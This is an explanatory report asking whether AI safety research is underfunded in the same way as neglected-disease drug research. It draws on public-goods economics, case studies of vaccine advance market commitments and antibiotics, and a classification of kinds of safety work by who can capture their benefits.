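# Is AI Safety a Market Failure Like Neglected-Disease Research?

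## The question and the economic terms it needs

AI safety work is research, testing and institution-building meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Its funders disagree about who will pay for it in the long run. Some think safety is a public good that markets underprovide, much as they underprovide drugs for diseases of the poor, so donors have to pay for it. Others think it is an input, like brakes in a car, that companies will buy because customers demand it.

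*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explains the economics behind the appeal to donors. A company bears the whole cost of a safety measure, but much of the benefit goes to people it cannot charge, so it may do too little. Countries, companies and research institutions can also hold back, hoping somebody else will pay.

Ralston makes the commercial case in *How profits can drive AI safety*. Ralston has a financial stake in the answer, having founded the Safe AI Fund, which invests in startups selling safety and security tools. The argument relies on the examples of air travel, where decades of safety engineering persuaded people to fly without worrying, and cybersecurity, an industry Ralston values at $300 billion. But Ralston concedes that profit alone is unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, such as existential threats from misaligned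 systems, and wants public investment for those. So the two camps overlap, and much of their disagreement is about how much of the work can be left to profit and how much needs public investment.

AI safety includes several kinds of work. Alignment researchers try to get AI systems to do what their designers intend. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside a model, and evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. Security staff keep attackers from stealing or subverting the systems, and policy specialists draft rules and build institutions to enforce them. Some of the costs of safety never appear in a research budget. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) count a delayed release, or a lucrative product that a company decides not to build, as a cost of developing AI responsibly.

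Philanthropy paid for much of the field's early growth. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, by the large funder Coefficient Giving, draws on ten years of grantmaking and describes total funding as still too low. AI companies now spend their own money on safety too, so it is unclear whether donors will remain as important.

### Market failure and five of its forms

A market failure occurs when buyers and sellers acting for themselves produce more or less of something than would be best for everyone affected. Pollution is the usual example. A polluter counts its own costs and profits but not its neighbours' health bills, so it produces more than it would if it had to pay those bills (Helbling 2010, *What Are Externalities?*). Companies do too little research, by contrast, because they count what they can earn from their discoveries but not what other people gain by building on them.

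Gaps like these don't always persist. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they do. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the parties might bargain instead. In Helbling's illustration, a landlord pays a factory to pollute less and comes out ahead if cleaner air raises rents by more than the payment. For this to work, property rights have to be clear, bargaining costs have to be low, and neither side can know much more than the other. A landlord and one factory might meet these conditions, but it is hard to picture the same deal between an AI company and everyone its systems might someday harm.

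Economists recognise many forms of market failure. Five matter for this question:

1. The people who benefit cannot pay. A bus company drops the route through the poorest part of town, where people most need a bus and can least afford the fare.
2. Knowledge spills over to those who did not pay. A café spends a year perfecting a new drink, and the café across the road copies it in a week. A spillover, in this sense, is a benefit of research that goes to people or firms who did not pay for it.
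3. Harm falls on outsiders. A driver saves money on worn tyres and skids into a pedestrian who had no part in the purchase. This is an external harm: damage that falls on people outside a sale and that the seller does not pay for. Economists say "negative externality".
4. Buyers cannot judge quality. Someone shopping for a used car can't tell a sound gearbox from a dying one, so offers a low price for both, and owners of good cars stop selling.
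5. Governments that could fix the problem gain too little from doing so. A town that treats its sewage pays the full bill, while the towns downstream get the clean river.

The last item is, strictly speaking, a failure of government action, the usual remedy for market failures, rather than of markets themselves. It belongs here because a problem will persist if no government wants to fix it.

Not everyone sorts the problems this way. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat missing information as a separate category and put rivalry between countries under market failures, but the problems they describe are much the same. Their example of harm to outsiders is an AI system that makes sexual images of people without their consent, where the product's price doesn't reflect the harm to the victims. Askell and colleagues compare the buyer of a complex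 AI system to an airline passenger, who has no way to check the aviation software. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a country benefits when other countries restrict dangerous AI capabilities but would rather keep its own advantage.

### The two tests for a public good

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use doesn't leave less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that people who don't pay can't be kept from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates both properties. A grain of rice is rival because if Bob eats it, Sally can't, but Bob can enjoy a Bruckner symphony without taking any of it away from her. A field is excludable because its owner can fence it off, but someone who pays for a streetlight can't stop the neighbours from seeing by it.

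Rice is both rivalrous and excludable, which makes it a private good. A film in a cinema is excludable but mostly not rivalrous, while fish in the open sea are rivalrous but not excludable. National defence is neither, which makes it a public good.

Excludability usually matters more than rivalry for who pays. In *Public Goods*, Cowen gives the example of a fireworks show worth ten dollars to everyone in town. People can watch from their backyards, so few will buy a ticket, and the show may never happen. If the organiser can move it to a closed field, selling tickets becomes a viable business.

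The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry illustrates this temptation to free-ride with a radio station that costs 150 to build and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth building, and if they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. But if Sally pays, Bob gains 100 by keeping his money and only 25 by splitting the cost. If she doesn't pay, he gains nothing by keeping his money and loses 50 by building the station himself. Either way, he does better by not paying. Sally faces the same payoffs, so neither pays and the station isn't built.

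Real people are less ruthless than this. When groups of students play such games in experiments, total contributions typically start at 40 to 60 percent of the best possible level and fall as the game repeats, though never to zero. Contributions are higher when players can talk face to face. So we should expect a public good to get some money, but too little. Neighbours also cooperate more easily than strangers on different continents, which makes goods with worldwide benefits harder to fund.

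A good can have spillovers without being a public good. *Public Goods*, a textbook chapter with the same title as Cowen's article, suggests that perhaps a third to a half of the social benefit of a new invention goes to people other than the inventor. The inventor still earns something from the rest. A public good is the extreme case, where a private firm could not expect to capture any of the benefit.

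Businesses have also long paid for public goods by tying them to something they can sell. Shopping malls provide lighting, benches and security, and recover the cost from what people buy in the shops. British ship owners paid for lighthouses through dues at the ports. The view that companies will fund AI safety rests on the same economic idea. If the same work makes a model both safer for the world and easier to sell, it is a joint product, and the sales can cover the cost. But this arrangement is vulnerable to competitors who use the public good without paying for it. If a mall offers free parking to everyone, a rival can build next door without a car park and undercut its prices. An AI company faces a similar problem when it pays for safety research that its competitors can read.

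### Underfunded compared with what?

Whether a field is underfunded depends on a benchmark, such as the funding needed for every project worth doing. A small field may meet that benchmark while a huge one falls short. Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that free markets underinvest in research "as compared with an ideal" because research is risky, inventors can capture only part of its value, and any number of people can use knowledge once it exists. He added that the shortfall is worse for basic research.

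For AI safety, the benchmark is the amount of spending that would be best for everyone affected, including people who never buy an AI product. Other benchmarks give different answers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on top of it. Competition generally pushes the product firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier, meanwhile, may spend less than is best for industry profit or for the welfare of the whole market, because it doesn't collect the full value of its safety work. Someone who looked only at the product firms could correctly report overspending by the standard of industry profit, yet miss underspending by the supplier.

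*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates the benchmark. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year. Jones's full model supports spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most scenarios, without counting future generations.

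This benchmark for total spending is shaky because it depends on how large the risk is and how much safety the money can buy. People still use it to measure the funding gap. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) uses it in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) to argue that spending is too low by a factor of more than a thousand. The post gives 1 to 8 percent of US GDP as $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, but if 1 percent is $290 billion, 8 percent is about $2.3 trillion. A gap that size isn't good evidence that more money would help unless there are useful things to spend it on.

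The phrase "best for everyone affected" is also hard to apply when some of those people cannot pay. If Bob wants the radio station as much as before but has only 30, he and Sally can together offer 130 towards its cost of 150, and by economists' usual test the station should not exist. That test measures need by willingness to pay, so it undercounts the needs of poor people. A strict economist might therefore call the missing bus route an injustice rather than a market failure. This report uses a broader definition that counts it as a market failure, because otherwise the comparison would leave out the best-known reason for funding neglected-disease research.

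### Who pays in the end

Philanthropy has a "leading role" in a field if it is the largest payer, or the only payer for some necessary part of the work. A donor who covers 2 percent of a hospital's budget has a leading role under the second definition if nobody else will pay for the burns unit. Donors could likewise keep a leading role even if company spending grew to many times what they give.

Whether that happens depends on which failure is at work, because each one points to a different long-run payer.

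| Main problem | Likely long-run payer |
|---|---|
| The people who benefit cannot pay | Donors and aid budgets, for as long as those people stay poor |
| Knowledge spills over | Government research budgets, or companies that pool their costs |
| Harm falls on outsiders | The companies that cause it, once a tax, a court or a regulator makes them |
| Buyers cannot judge quality | Buyers and sellers, through fees for tests they trust |
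| Governments gain too little from acting | Donors, unless countries agree to share the cost or one of them gains enough to act alone |

These are predictions about who could pay, and any of them may fail. Cowen warns that governments have weaknesses too, such as poorly informed voters and self-serving politicians, so a market failure doesn't guarantee that the state will do better.

The remedies can also be combined. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the standard case for public grants to exploratory safety research, which is that the research has high upfront costs and its results spread to others. It also describes a less common option, in which the law requires AI companies to buy insurance and the insurer is a mutual they own together. The companies would then, in effect, have to share the cost of safety research.

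For donors, the main difference is whether their role is temporary or permanent. If the problem is spillovers or external harm, philanthropy can pay for the early research, and perhaps for the campaign to change the law, and then hand over to a ministry or to the companies. If no government gains enough to act, there may be nobody to hand over to. Blomquist and colleagues note that, as an exception, a state with enough resources and enough at stake may provide a global public good for its own benefit, whatever other countries do.

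Poverty is the obvious explanation for the missing drugs, but a weaker one for any shortfall in AI safety work. Serious AI accidents would also threaten people in rich countries, and those people and their governments have money. If safety work falls short of the benchmark, the other four failures must explain most of the gap.

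## What fails in research on neglected diseases

A neglected disease mostly affects poor people, so expected sales do not cover the cost of developing a drug for it. One example is sleeping sickness, a parasitic infection that tsetse flies carry. In the late 1990s doctors still treated it with melarsoprol, an arsenic compound that killed about one in 20 patients. A safer drug existed, but its manufacturer had stopped making it in 1995 because it made no profit, as Anderson recounts in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* (2026). Scientists had already finished the research on that drug, but the people who needed it couldn't pay enough to keep it in production.

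### How a drug earns back its cost

A company developing a drug pays for laboratory work and then for several rounds of trials in people. Most candidates fail, so the few that succeed have to cover the cost of the rest. Nearly all of this spending comes before the first sale, and making the pills afterwards is usually cheap.

A rival that skipped the research could then sell the same pill for slightly more than it costs to make. The inventor would have to match that price and would never recover what it spent on research. A patent prevents this by barring anyone else from selling the drug without permission for about 20 years from the filing date. Trials use up much of that time, but in the remaining years the company can charge far more than the manufacturing cost. Patents are therefore a remedy for spillovers, and they work fairly well for new drugs.

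Patents only work if somebody can pay the higher price. Suppose two drugs each cost $500 million to develop, counting failures, and $1 per course of treatment to make. Each has ten years of patent left when it goes on sale.

| | Drug for a rich-country disease | Drug for a poor-country disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated each year | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Affordable price per course | $2,000 | $3 |
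| Ten-year earnings after manufacturing costs | about $2 billion | $20 million |
| Earnings as a share of development cost | about 400 percent | 4 percent |

The second drug would treat ten times as many people, but the company would lose almost everything it spent on the drug. To break even, it would have to charge $51 a course, which is 17 times what the patients can afford. A longer patent would hardly help, since ten more years would bring in only another $20 million.

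The drug is still worth developing if we count the patients' lives. If one in 20 patients would die without it, it saves 500,000 people over ten years. Developing and manufacturing it costs $510 million, or about $1,000 per life saved, compared with the $10 million at which US policymakers value a life.

Real patents have the same limit. In *Intellectual Property and the Availability of Pharmaceuticals in Poor Countries*, Lanjouw (2002) examined the World Trade Organization's requirement that members protect drug patents. She concluded that patents would not attract much private investment in drugs for diseases that mainly affect poor countries, because purchasing power there is too low.

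### Three types of disease

In 2001 the World Health Organization's Commission on Macroeconomics and Health sorted diseases by where the patients live:

- Type I diseases, such as diabetes and measles, are common in rich and poor countries alike.
- Type II diseases, such as HIV/AIDS and tuberculosis, occur in both, but most of the patients live in poor countries.
- Type III diseases, such as sleeping sickness and river blindness, occur almost entirely in poor countries.

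Companies study diabetes because rich patients will pay for the results. A poor diabetic may have to wait years for an affordable version, but the research still gets done. Tuberculosis gets some commercial research, though less than the number of patients would justify, and sleeping sickness gets almost none. Poverty among patients therefore stops research only when hardly anyone with money has the same disease. On this scale, a serious AI accident looks like diabetes, a Type I disease, meaning one that affects many people in both rich and poor countries.

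Governments of poor countries could in principle pool their money and buy the research themselves. The economist Michael Kremer explained in *Pharmaceuticals and the Developing World* (2002) why they mostly don't. A malaria drug would help dozens of countries, so each one is tempted to wait for another to fund it. Companies also avoid this research because they know that once they have paid to develop a drug, a government that buys in bulk can push the price down to little more than the cost of manufacturing.

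Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) counts it among the reasons for weak vaccine research, alongside low purchasing power. The paper adds a third reason specific to infectious disease. When enough of your neighbours get vaccinated, you are less likely to catch the disease, so you have less reason to pay for a dose yourself.

### The record since 1975

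*Drug Development For Neglected Diseases* (Trouiller, Olliaro and colleagues, 2002) is the best-known count of new drugs for these diseases. It draws on the medical literature and the records of American and European regulators. Of the 1,393 new products that reached the market between 1975 and 1999, it reports that 16, or 1.1 percent, were for neglected diseases. Those diseases made up about 12 percent of the world's burden of ill health. A later analysis of the same years used different approval records and found 32 such products, still little more than 2 percent of the total.

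Pedrique, Strub-Wourgaft and colleagues (2013), in *The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases (2000–11)*, repeated the count for the following 12 years with a list of 49 diseases. Regulators and the World Health Organization approved or recommended 850 new products, of which 37, or 4 percent, were for neglected diseases. Only four of the 336 new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) were for neglected diseases, three for malaria and one for diarrhoeal disease. By comparison, 81 were for cancer, which had less than half the burden of the neglected diseases.

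Excluding vaccines, approvals for neglected diseases rose to 2.4 a year in 2000–2011, from 0.6 or 1.3 a year in the earlier period, depending on the study. The studies define diseases and products differently, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Most of the newer products were new uses, doses or combinations of existing medicines. Still, nearly half of the new drugs for neglected diseases made the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines, compared with 4 percent of new products for everything else, though the list favours cheap medicines for infections in poor countries.

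One of the products was zinc, as a treatment for diarrhoea. A department of the World Health Organization sponsored it. No company did, and companies had little reason to, because anyone can sell zinc and a firm that paid for the trials would also have helped its competitors. Patents protect new molecules well but new uses of old ones badly, so some of the spillover problem remains even in the drug industry.

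The list of companies behind the 37 products fits the view that demand is missing. Regional generic manufacturers and public bodies registered 30 of them. Large drug companies registered the other seven, and Pedrique and colleagues note that the industry kept to diseases with large volumes or a potential market: malaria, rotavirus and Japanese encephalitis.

Comparing a disease's share of new drugs with its share of ill health can mislead, however. Diarrhoeal diseases account for nearly half of the neglected-disease burden in these figures, but clean water and rehydration salts would remove much of it without any new drug. A better test is whether doctors lack a vital means of preventing or treating a disease. Of the 49 diseases, 11 had no such gap, and another 25 had gaps that researchers were trying to fill in clinical trials. The remaining 13, including Buruli ulcer, an infection that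 destroys skin, had gaps and no trials. That is strong evidence of underfunding, regardless of how many new drugs other diseases get.

### Push funding: paying for the research

Push funding is money, such as a grant, that a funder pays for research before anyone knows the results. In this field, it mainly goes through product development partnerships. These non-profits raise money from governments and foundations, decide which drug candidates to pursue, and work with companies, universities and clinics on development and trials. A company can contribute its compounds and factories without having to recover the whole development cost from patients.

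Funders set up about a dozen of these partnerships around the turn of the century. One of them, the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), worked with the drug company Sanofi on acoziborole, which cures sleeping sickness with a single dose of tablets. The Democratic Republic of the Congo registered the drug in June 2026, about three decades after the safer alternative to arsenic went out of production.

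DNDi argues that private companies very rarely invest in tropical diseases of this kind unless a non-profit partnership starts the work. It has an interest in that conclusion, and three people who worked there co-wrote the 2013 study, but data from the trial registries also support it. Non-profits sponsored only 15 percent of the 123 products in trials at the end of 2011, but these included all three new chemical entities for the neglected tropical diseases on the World Health Organization's list.

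Devex's *The new reality of R&D funding for neglected tropical diseases* cites an estimate by the research group Policy Cures Research that each dollar spent on neglected-disease products yields $405 in social and economic benefits. The number is hard to take literally, but even one hundredth of that return would justify the spending. A company selling to poor patients could collect very little of the benefit.

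Push funding has two weaknesses. Funders have to choose projects in advance, and Kremer and colleagues point out that the researchers asking for money know more about their chances of success than the funder does. The money can also stop. Anderson reports that funding for the partnerships' neglected-disease research fell for five years in a row, to a record low in 2023. The Gates Foundation, by far their largest backer, cut its grants to them by nearly a quarter in 2024. The UK raised its contribution by 55 percent that year, from $40 million, but is now shrinking its aid budget. At a Berlin summit in 2026, Veronika von Messling, a senior official in the German research ministry, praised the partnerships as "an amazingly good deal" but warned them that doing good work would no longer guarantee their funding.

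### Pull funding: paying for the result

Pull funding is a promise to pay for a result once it exists, such as a prize or an agreement to buy a product. The funder doesn't have to predict which company will succeed and pays nothing if they all fail. The company carries the risk, so it has to trust the funder to keep the promise.

In 2004, Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed a version for vaccines, the advance market commitment. Donors pledge to top up the price of a vaccine that does not exist yet, and in return the manufacturer agrees to keep its price close to the cost of production. This deals with poverty, and it also deals with the hold-up problem because the donors commit before the company invests and can't beat the price down afterwards.

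The first commitment was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. It was then killing more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries every year, by the World Health Organization's estimate. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the scheme opened in 2009 under Gavi, the international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. It worked like this:

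1. Companies competed for ten-year supply contracts and agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose.
2. Each company reserved a share of the fund by promising a volume. Planners expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a promise of 30 million secured 15 percent of the money, or $225 million.
3. Gavi paid out that share as a bonus on each of the early doses, on top of the price.

Without the second step, donors would only pay a bonus per dose. A company with no rivals could then build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, though more slowly, and the children it couldn't supply would go without doses.

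In 2010 the drug companies GSK and Pfizer each signed up to supply 30 million doses a year. The price per dose later fell to $2.90, while lower-income countries in the Americas paid $12 or more and the US government paid $137. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine. By 2018 nearly half of the children it was meant for in those countries were getting it, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues report that more than 150 million children were immunised and an estimated 700,000 lives were saved.

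The commitment's effect on research is much less clear. When the donors made their pledge, a vaccine against the strains common in rich countries was already on the market, and vaccines covering the strains in poor countries were in late-stage trials, so the commitment can't have caused the early research on those vaccines. It most likely affected research on a third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, which qualified for the scheme in 2019. But that vaccine also received a lot of push funding, so nobody can say how much the promised purchases mattered.

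Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valid way of knowing what would have happened without the scheme. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period with no advance commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. They calculate that if its coverage had risen at the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

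This is a comparison between two vaccines, and its authors helped to design the scheme. They give sensible reasons why the other vaccines of the period were poor comparisons, but two products can differ in many ways besides how donors paid for them. Outside reviewers in *Unjournal Evals* saw obvious further checks to run on the estimates.

Activists also criticized the price, arguing that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less, but they argue that paying too little would have been a worse mistake than paying too much. They calculate that, under assumptions about what else the money could have bought, $2 would have been a worse choice than $3.50 even if it carried only a 4 percent risk of the companies withdrawing.

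The pneumococcal case is decent evidence that a promise to buy a vaccine gets factories built and children vaccinated sooner. It provides almost no evidence on whether such a promise can persuade a company to start research from scratch, which was the original idea. Funders also can't just copy the terms. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) models the negotiation between a donor and a supplier and finds that the best design changes markedly with how far along the product is. Politics favours nearly finished products, because their makers have a reason to lobby and politicians like results before they leave office.

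### Governments pay most of the bill

Governments supplied 63 percent of the $4.17 billion spent on neglected-disease research in 2023, according to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), which summarises the annual G-FINDER survey of funders. Philanthropy, mostly the Gates Foundation, gave $929 million, or about 22 percent, so industry supplied roughly 15 percent. Total funding fell again in 2024, by nearly $97 million, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa*.

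Taxpayers cover most of the cost of neglected-disease research, the standard example of a market that can't fund itself. Even at a record low, the government share was almost three times the philanthropic share. So even if AI safety failed in exactly the same way, it wouldn't follow that donors should expect to pay for most of it.

Governments fund some of this research out of self-interest. Devex's *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions* describes an effort to persuade governments to keep paying by showing them what they gain at home. A research ministry likes funding its own country's universities, even if the health ministry has little interest in river blindness. About two-thirds of the money goes to HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, while research on trachoma, an infection that causes blindness, received none in 2023.

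Philanthropic donors matter more than their 22 percent share suggests because they help fund product development. Pedrique and colleagues observed in 2013 that government money was shifting towards basic research and away from this later work, which industry and philanthropy usually fund. The partnerships that turn promising molecules into medicines rely heavily on one foundation, so philanthropy's leading role at that stage is vulnerable to changes in a single budget.

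### Antibiotics: patients who can pay

Poverty alone doesn't explain the lack of investment, because even drugs that rich countries badly need can fail to attract it. Hospitals need new antibiotics because bacteria evolve resistance to existing ones, yet Pedrique and colleagues mention that other researchers have found the same shortage of new drugs in antibiotics as in neglected diseases.

A good new antibiotic should be used rarely, because the more often doctors use it, the sooner bacteria become resistant. Doctors therefore save it for infections that nothing else can treat, which limits sales while the patent runs. The rich-country drug in the table above earned about $2 billion over ten years from 100,000 patients a year. If it were an antibiotic reserved for the 10,000 who have no alternative, it would earn $200 million over the same period at the same price, less than half of what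 it cost to develop.

The American firm Achaogen, for example, won approval in 2018 for plazomicin, an antibiotic against resistant urinary infections, and filed for bankruptcy the following year.

A higher price per dose would help, but it would not capture most of an antibiotic's value. Anyone having a hip replaced is safer because a working antibiotic exists in case the wound gets infected. The great majority of these patients never take the drug, so they pay nothing for that protection, and the company has no way to charge them. Overuse also harms other people, because it helps breed resistant bacteria that can infect them.

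England's health service has tried a remedy that fits the problem. Since 2022 it has paid a fixed annual fee of up to £10 million for each of two new antibiotics, however many doses its hospitals use. This is a form of pull funding that pays for the drugs to be available.

For AI safety, antibiotics may be the closer parallel, because their market fails even though the patients can pay.

### Which of the five failures hold

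Patients can't reliably judge the quality of a medicine, but regulators test drugs on their behalf. In 2001 the World Health Organization added a prequalification scheme that vets medicines for diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis, and all seven of the new tuberculosis products in the 2013 study came through it.

Outsiders are harmed only in the sense that infections spread, so a vaccine or cure also protects people who didn't buy it. A drug company that ignores sleeping sickness doesn't cause that harm, so it has done nothing harmful that a tax or lawsuit could target.

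| Failure | Does it hold for neglected diseases? |
|---|---|
| The people who benefit cannot pay | Yes. This is the main cause |
| Knowledge spills over | Partly. Patents cover new drugs, but basic science and new uses of old medicines still need outside money |
| Harm falls on outsiders | Weakly, through infection |
| Buyers cannot judge quality | Mostly no, because regulators test medicines |
| Governments gain too little from acting | Partly. Countries wait for one another, yet governments still pay about 63 percent |

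## Which safety work is a public good

A drug company can patent a pill and sell it. AI safety researchers rarely produce anything so easy to sell, so spillovers could be a bigger problem for their work than for new drugs. The size of the problem depends on the kind of work. Protecting a model from theft mostly benefits the company that owns it, while anyone who can follow the maths can use a published theorem for free.

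### Knowledge and effort

Safety knowledge passes both tests for a public good once it is published. If a developer publishes a method for training a chatbot to refuse requests for help with bioweapons, every other developer can read it, and one company's use of it doesn't prevent another's.

A rival still has to apply the method to its own model, which takes staff and computing time and may make the model refuse too many harmless questions. The rival bears the cost of this safety effort, but the benefits are partly public, because people who never use the chatbot are also less likely to die in an attack planned with its help.

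A company can publish excellent research and then skip the tests on its own next release, while a company that does no research can carefully apply what others have found. So a donor who pays for research and gives away the results solves only part of the problem, because donors usually can't make companies use them.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a model of AI companies racing one another. It separates effort, the share of its computing power that a company gives to safety research, from the knowledge that accumulates as a result. With Gan's illustrative numbers, a year of research at the normal rate cuts the risk at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. Knowledge keeps protecting later AI models, whereas a company has to repeat its precautions with each release.

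The inputs to research are private goods. Blomquist and colleagues point out that computing power, funding and skilled people are rival (a researcher can't spend the same week on two companies' problems) and excludable, even when the knowledge they produce is neither.

### Eight kinds of safety work

The table applies the two tests to eight kinds of work. The entries are rough, because each kind covers many different projects.

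| Kind of work | Who can use the result | Can its owner keep it secret or sell it? | Does it improve a product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | Any developer that learns the method | Yes, as part of the product | Yes, greatly |
| Blocking misuse | Any developer that learns the technique | Yes, and publishing some details would help attackers | Somewhat, though refusals annoy customers |
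| Securing model weights | Mainly the owner of the model | Yes | Indirectly, by protecting the owner's main asset |
| Interpretability | Developers and outside researchers | Partly. Papers spread, but in-house tools need not | Perhaps, by helping engineers find faults |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Developers, regulators and academics | Yes, and a leak can ruin a test | Hardly |
| Alignment theory | Anyone who can follow it | It is hard to sell | Not soon |
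| Safety of many interacting agents | Every company whose systems meet | It is hard to sell to one company at a time | Little, unless others adopt it too |
| Verifying agreements | Every party to the agreement | Secrecy would defeat the purpose | No |

Training a model to follow instructions is the clearest joint product. In one widely used technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers people would rate highly. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), a forum post about what companies publish, says researchers intended this as an alignment technique. The technique made chatbots possible, and the profits paid for more powerful models. Companies don't need a grant to improve it. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) suggests that governments and others acting in the public interest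 should specifically support alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and can try to remove its safeguards. The company that owns the weights therefore has a strong reason to guard them. But outsiders also benefit when criminals can't get the model, so the company may still spend less on security than would be best for everyone.

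Safeguards against misuse are harder to classify. A developer suffers bad publicity if its model helps a criminal, but most of the victims are outsiders. Companies share some of this work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a common framework on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are non-rival only up to a point. A thousand companies can use the same test, but if the questions leak into training data, a model may already have seen the answers, which would make its score mean little. A detailed test on handling viruses could also teach a reader something dangerous. The owners of such tests therefore share them with a restricted group. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* (2025) describes a virology test with 322 questions, which safety teams,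 regulators and academics working on biological risks can obtain. Economists call this a club good because all members can use it without using it up, and the club can exclude everyone else.

Interpretability research could be a public good or a private one. *Position* (2025) proposes that governments require the leading companies to release a small open counterpart of each large model. Outsiders would study the small model and build tools that the company could use on the large one. The company would pay for one extra training run, and everybody would get the tools. The plan depends on tools built for small models also working on large ones, and they may not always do so.

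The last three rows of the table are the closest to pure public goods. In *The case for independent AI safety funding*, the ARM Fund lists alignment theory, interpretability on small models, and adversarial robustness (a system's resistance to inputs designed to fool it) among the areas that company labs largely neglect. The fund has an obvious interest in making this claim, because it raises money for researchers outside the big companies.

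*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considers what the companies stood to gain from each line of research. Three areas seemed unlikely to attract the companies: the safety of interacting agents, systems that are safe by design, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study them. The survey is more than two years old and covers only published work, but it is easy to see why the incentive is weak for interacting agents. A company that teaches its agents to deal honestly with other companies' agents gains little unless the others do the same.

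Methods for verifying agreements would let one party check, for example, that another hasn't secretly trained a model above an agreed size. Both sides have to trust the method, so both need to know how it works. Any customers would mostly be governments.

Blomquist and colleagues instead sort safety work by whether sharing it would also spread dangerous capabilities. They regard incident procedures, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms as fairly separate from capabilities, and much technical alignment research as closely connected with them. Work that doesn't make models more capable is safer to share, but companies have less reason to fund it than work that does.

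### A method that no developer will buy alone

Suppose a new interpretability method would cost $100 million to develop, and any developer could then use it. It would be worth $40 million to each of five developers. A company that paid for it alone would lose $60 million, so nobody funds it, although it would be worth $200 million to the five together.

If the five developers split the bill evenly, each would pay $20 million and come out $20 million ahead. But if four of them pay $25 million each, the fifth gets its $40 million benefit without paying, so every developer would prefer to let the others pay.

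If one developer were so much larger that the method was worth $150 million to it, it would pay the whole $100 million and still be $50 million ahead. The other four would each get a benefit worth $40 million without paying anything.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, derives the same pattern for computer systems whose reliability depends on several parties. Party 1 puts in effort x₁ at a cost of c₁ per unit, and a working system is worth v₁ to it. P is the probability that the system works, which depends on everyone's effort. With two parties whose efforts add up, party 1 chooses x₁ to maximise

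v₁P(x₁ + x₂) − c₁x₁

Party 1 stops when v₁P′ = c₁, where one more unit of effort would bring it only as much as the unit costs. The party with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and the other does none. If party 1 is also the cheapest provider, it would have to continue until (v₁ + v₂)P′ = c₁ to reach the best combined outcome, but it stops earlier because it has no reason to count v₂.

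A large developer therefore solves only part of the problem. Suppose a better version of the method would cost another $100 million, and would be worth a further $60 million to the large developer and $30 million to each of the others. The total extra benefit would be $180 million, but nobody would build the better version. These figures also leave out the benefit to everyone who isn't a developer.

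Other things equal, a concentrated industry should fund more of its own safety research. If the original five developers merged, the combined company would gain the full $200 million, so it would be willing to pay the $100 million cost. If 20 small developers shared the same benefit, each would gain $10 million, and at least ten would have to cooperate to cover the cost. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so the industry is closer to the five-developer case.

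In the cases Gan calculates, with up to five developers, the total risk of catastrophe also rises with the number of developers. But Gan holds the share of computing power used for safety fixed, so this result isn't evidence about who funds research. The increase comes from racing and from having more places where something can go wrong.

### Paying for it together

Joint funding is the obvious private solution. The five developers could sign a contract under which each pays $20 million if the others do, so none is tempted to wait for the others to pay.

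Joint funding can pay for work that a single company might not, and the AI industry has a small example. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund began in October 2023 with a little over $10 million for independent research. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that a second round, in December 2025, gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. Two of the 11 dealt with systems of many interacting agents, one of the areas that Delaney and Guest thought companies were unlikely to pursue.

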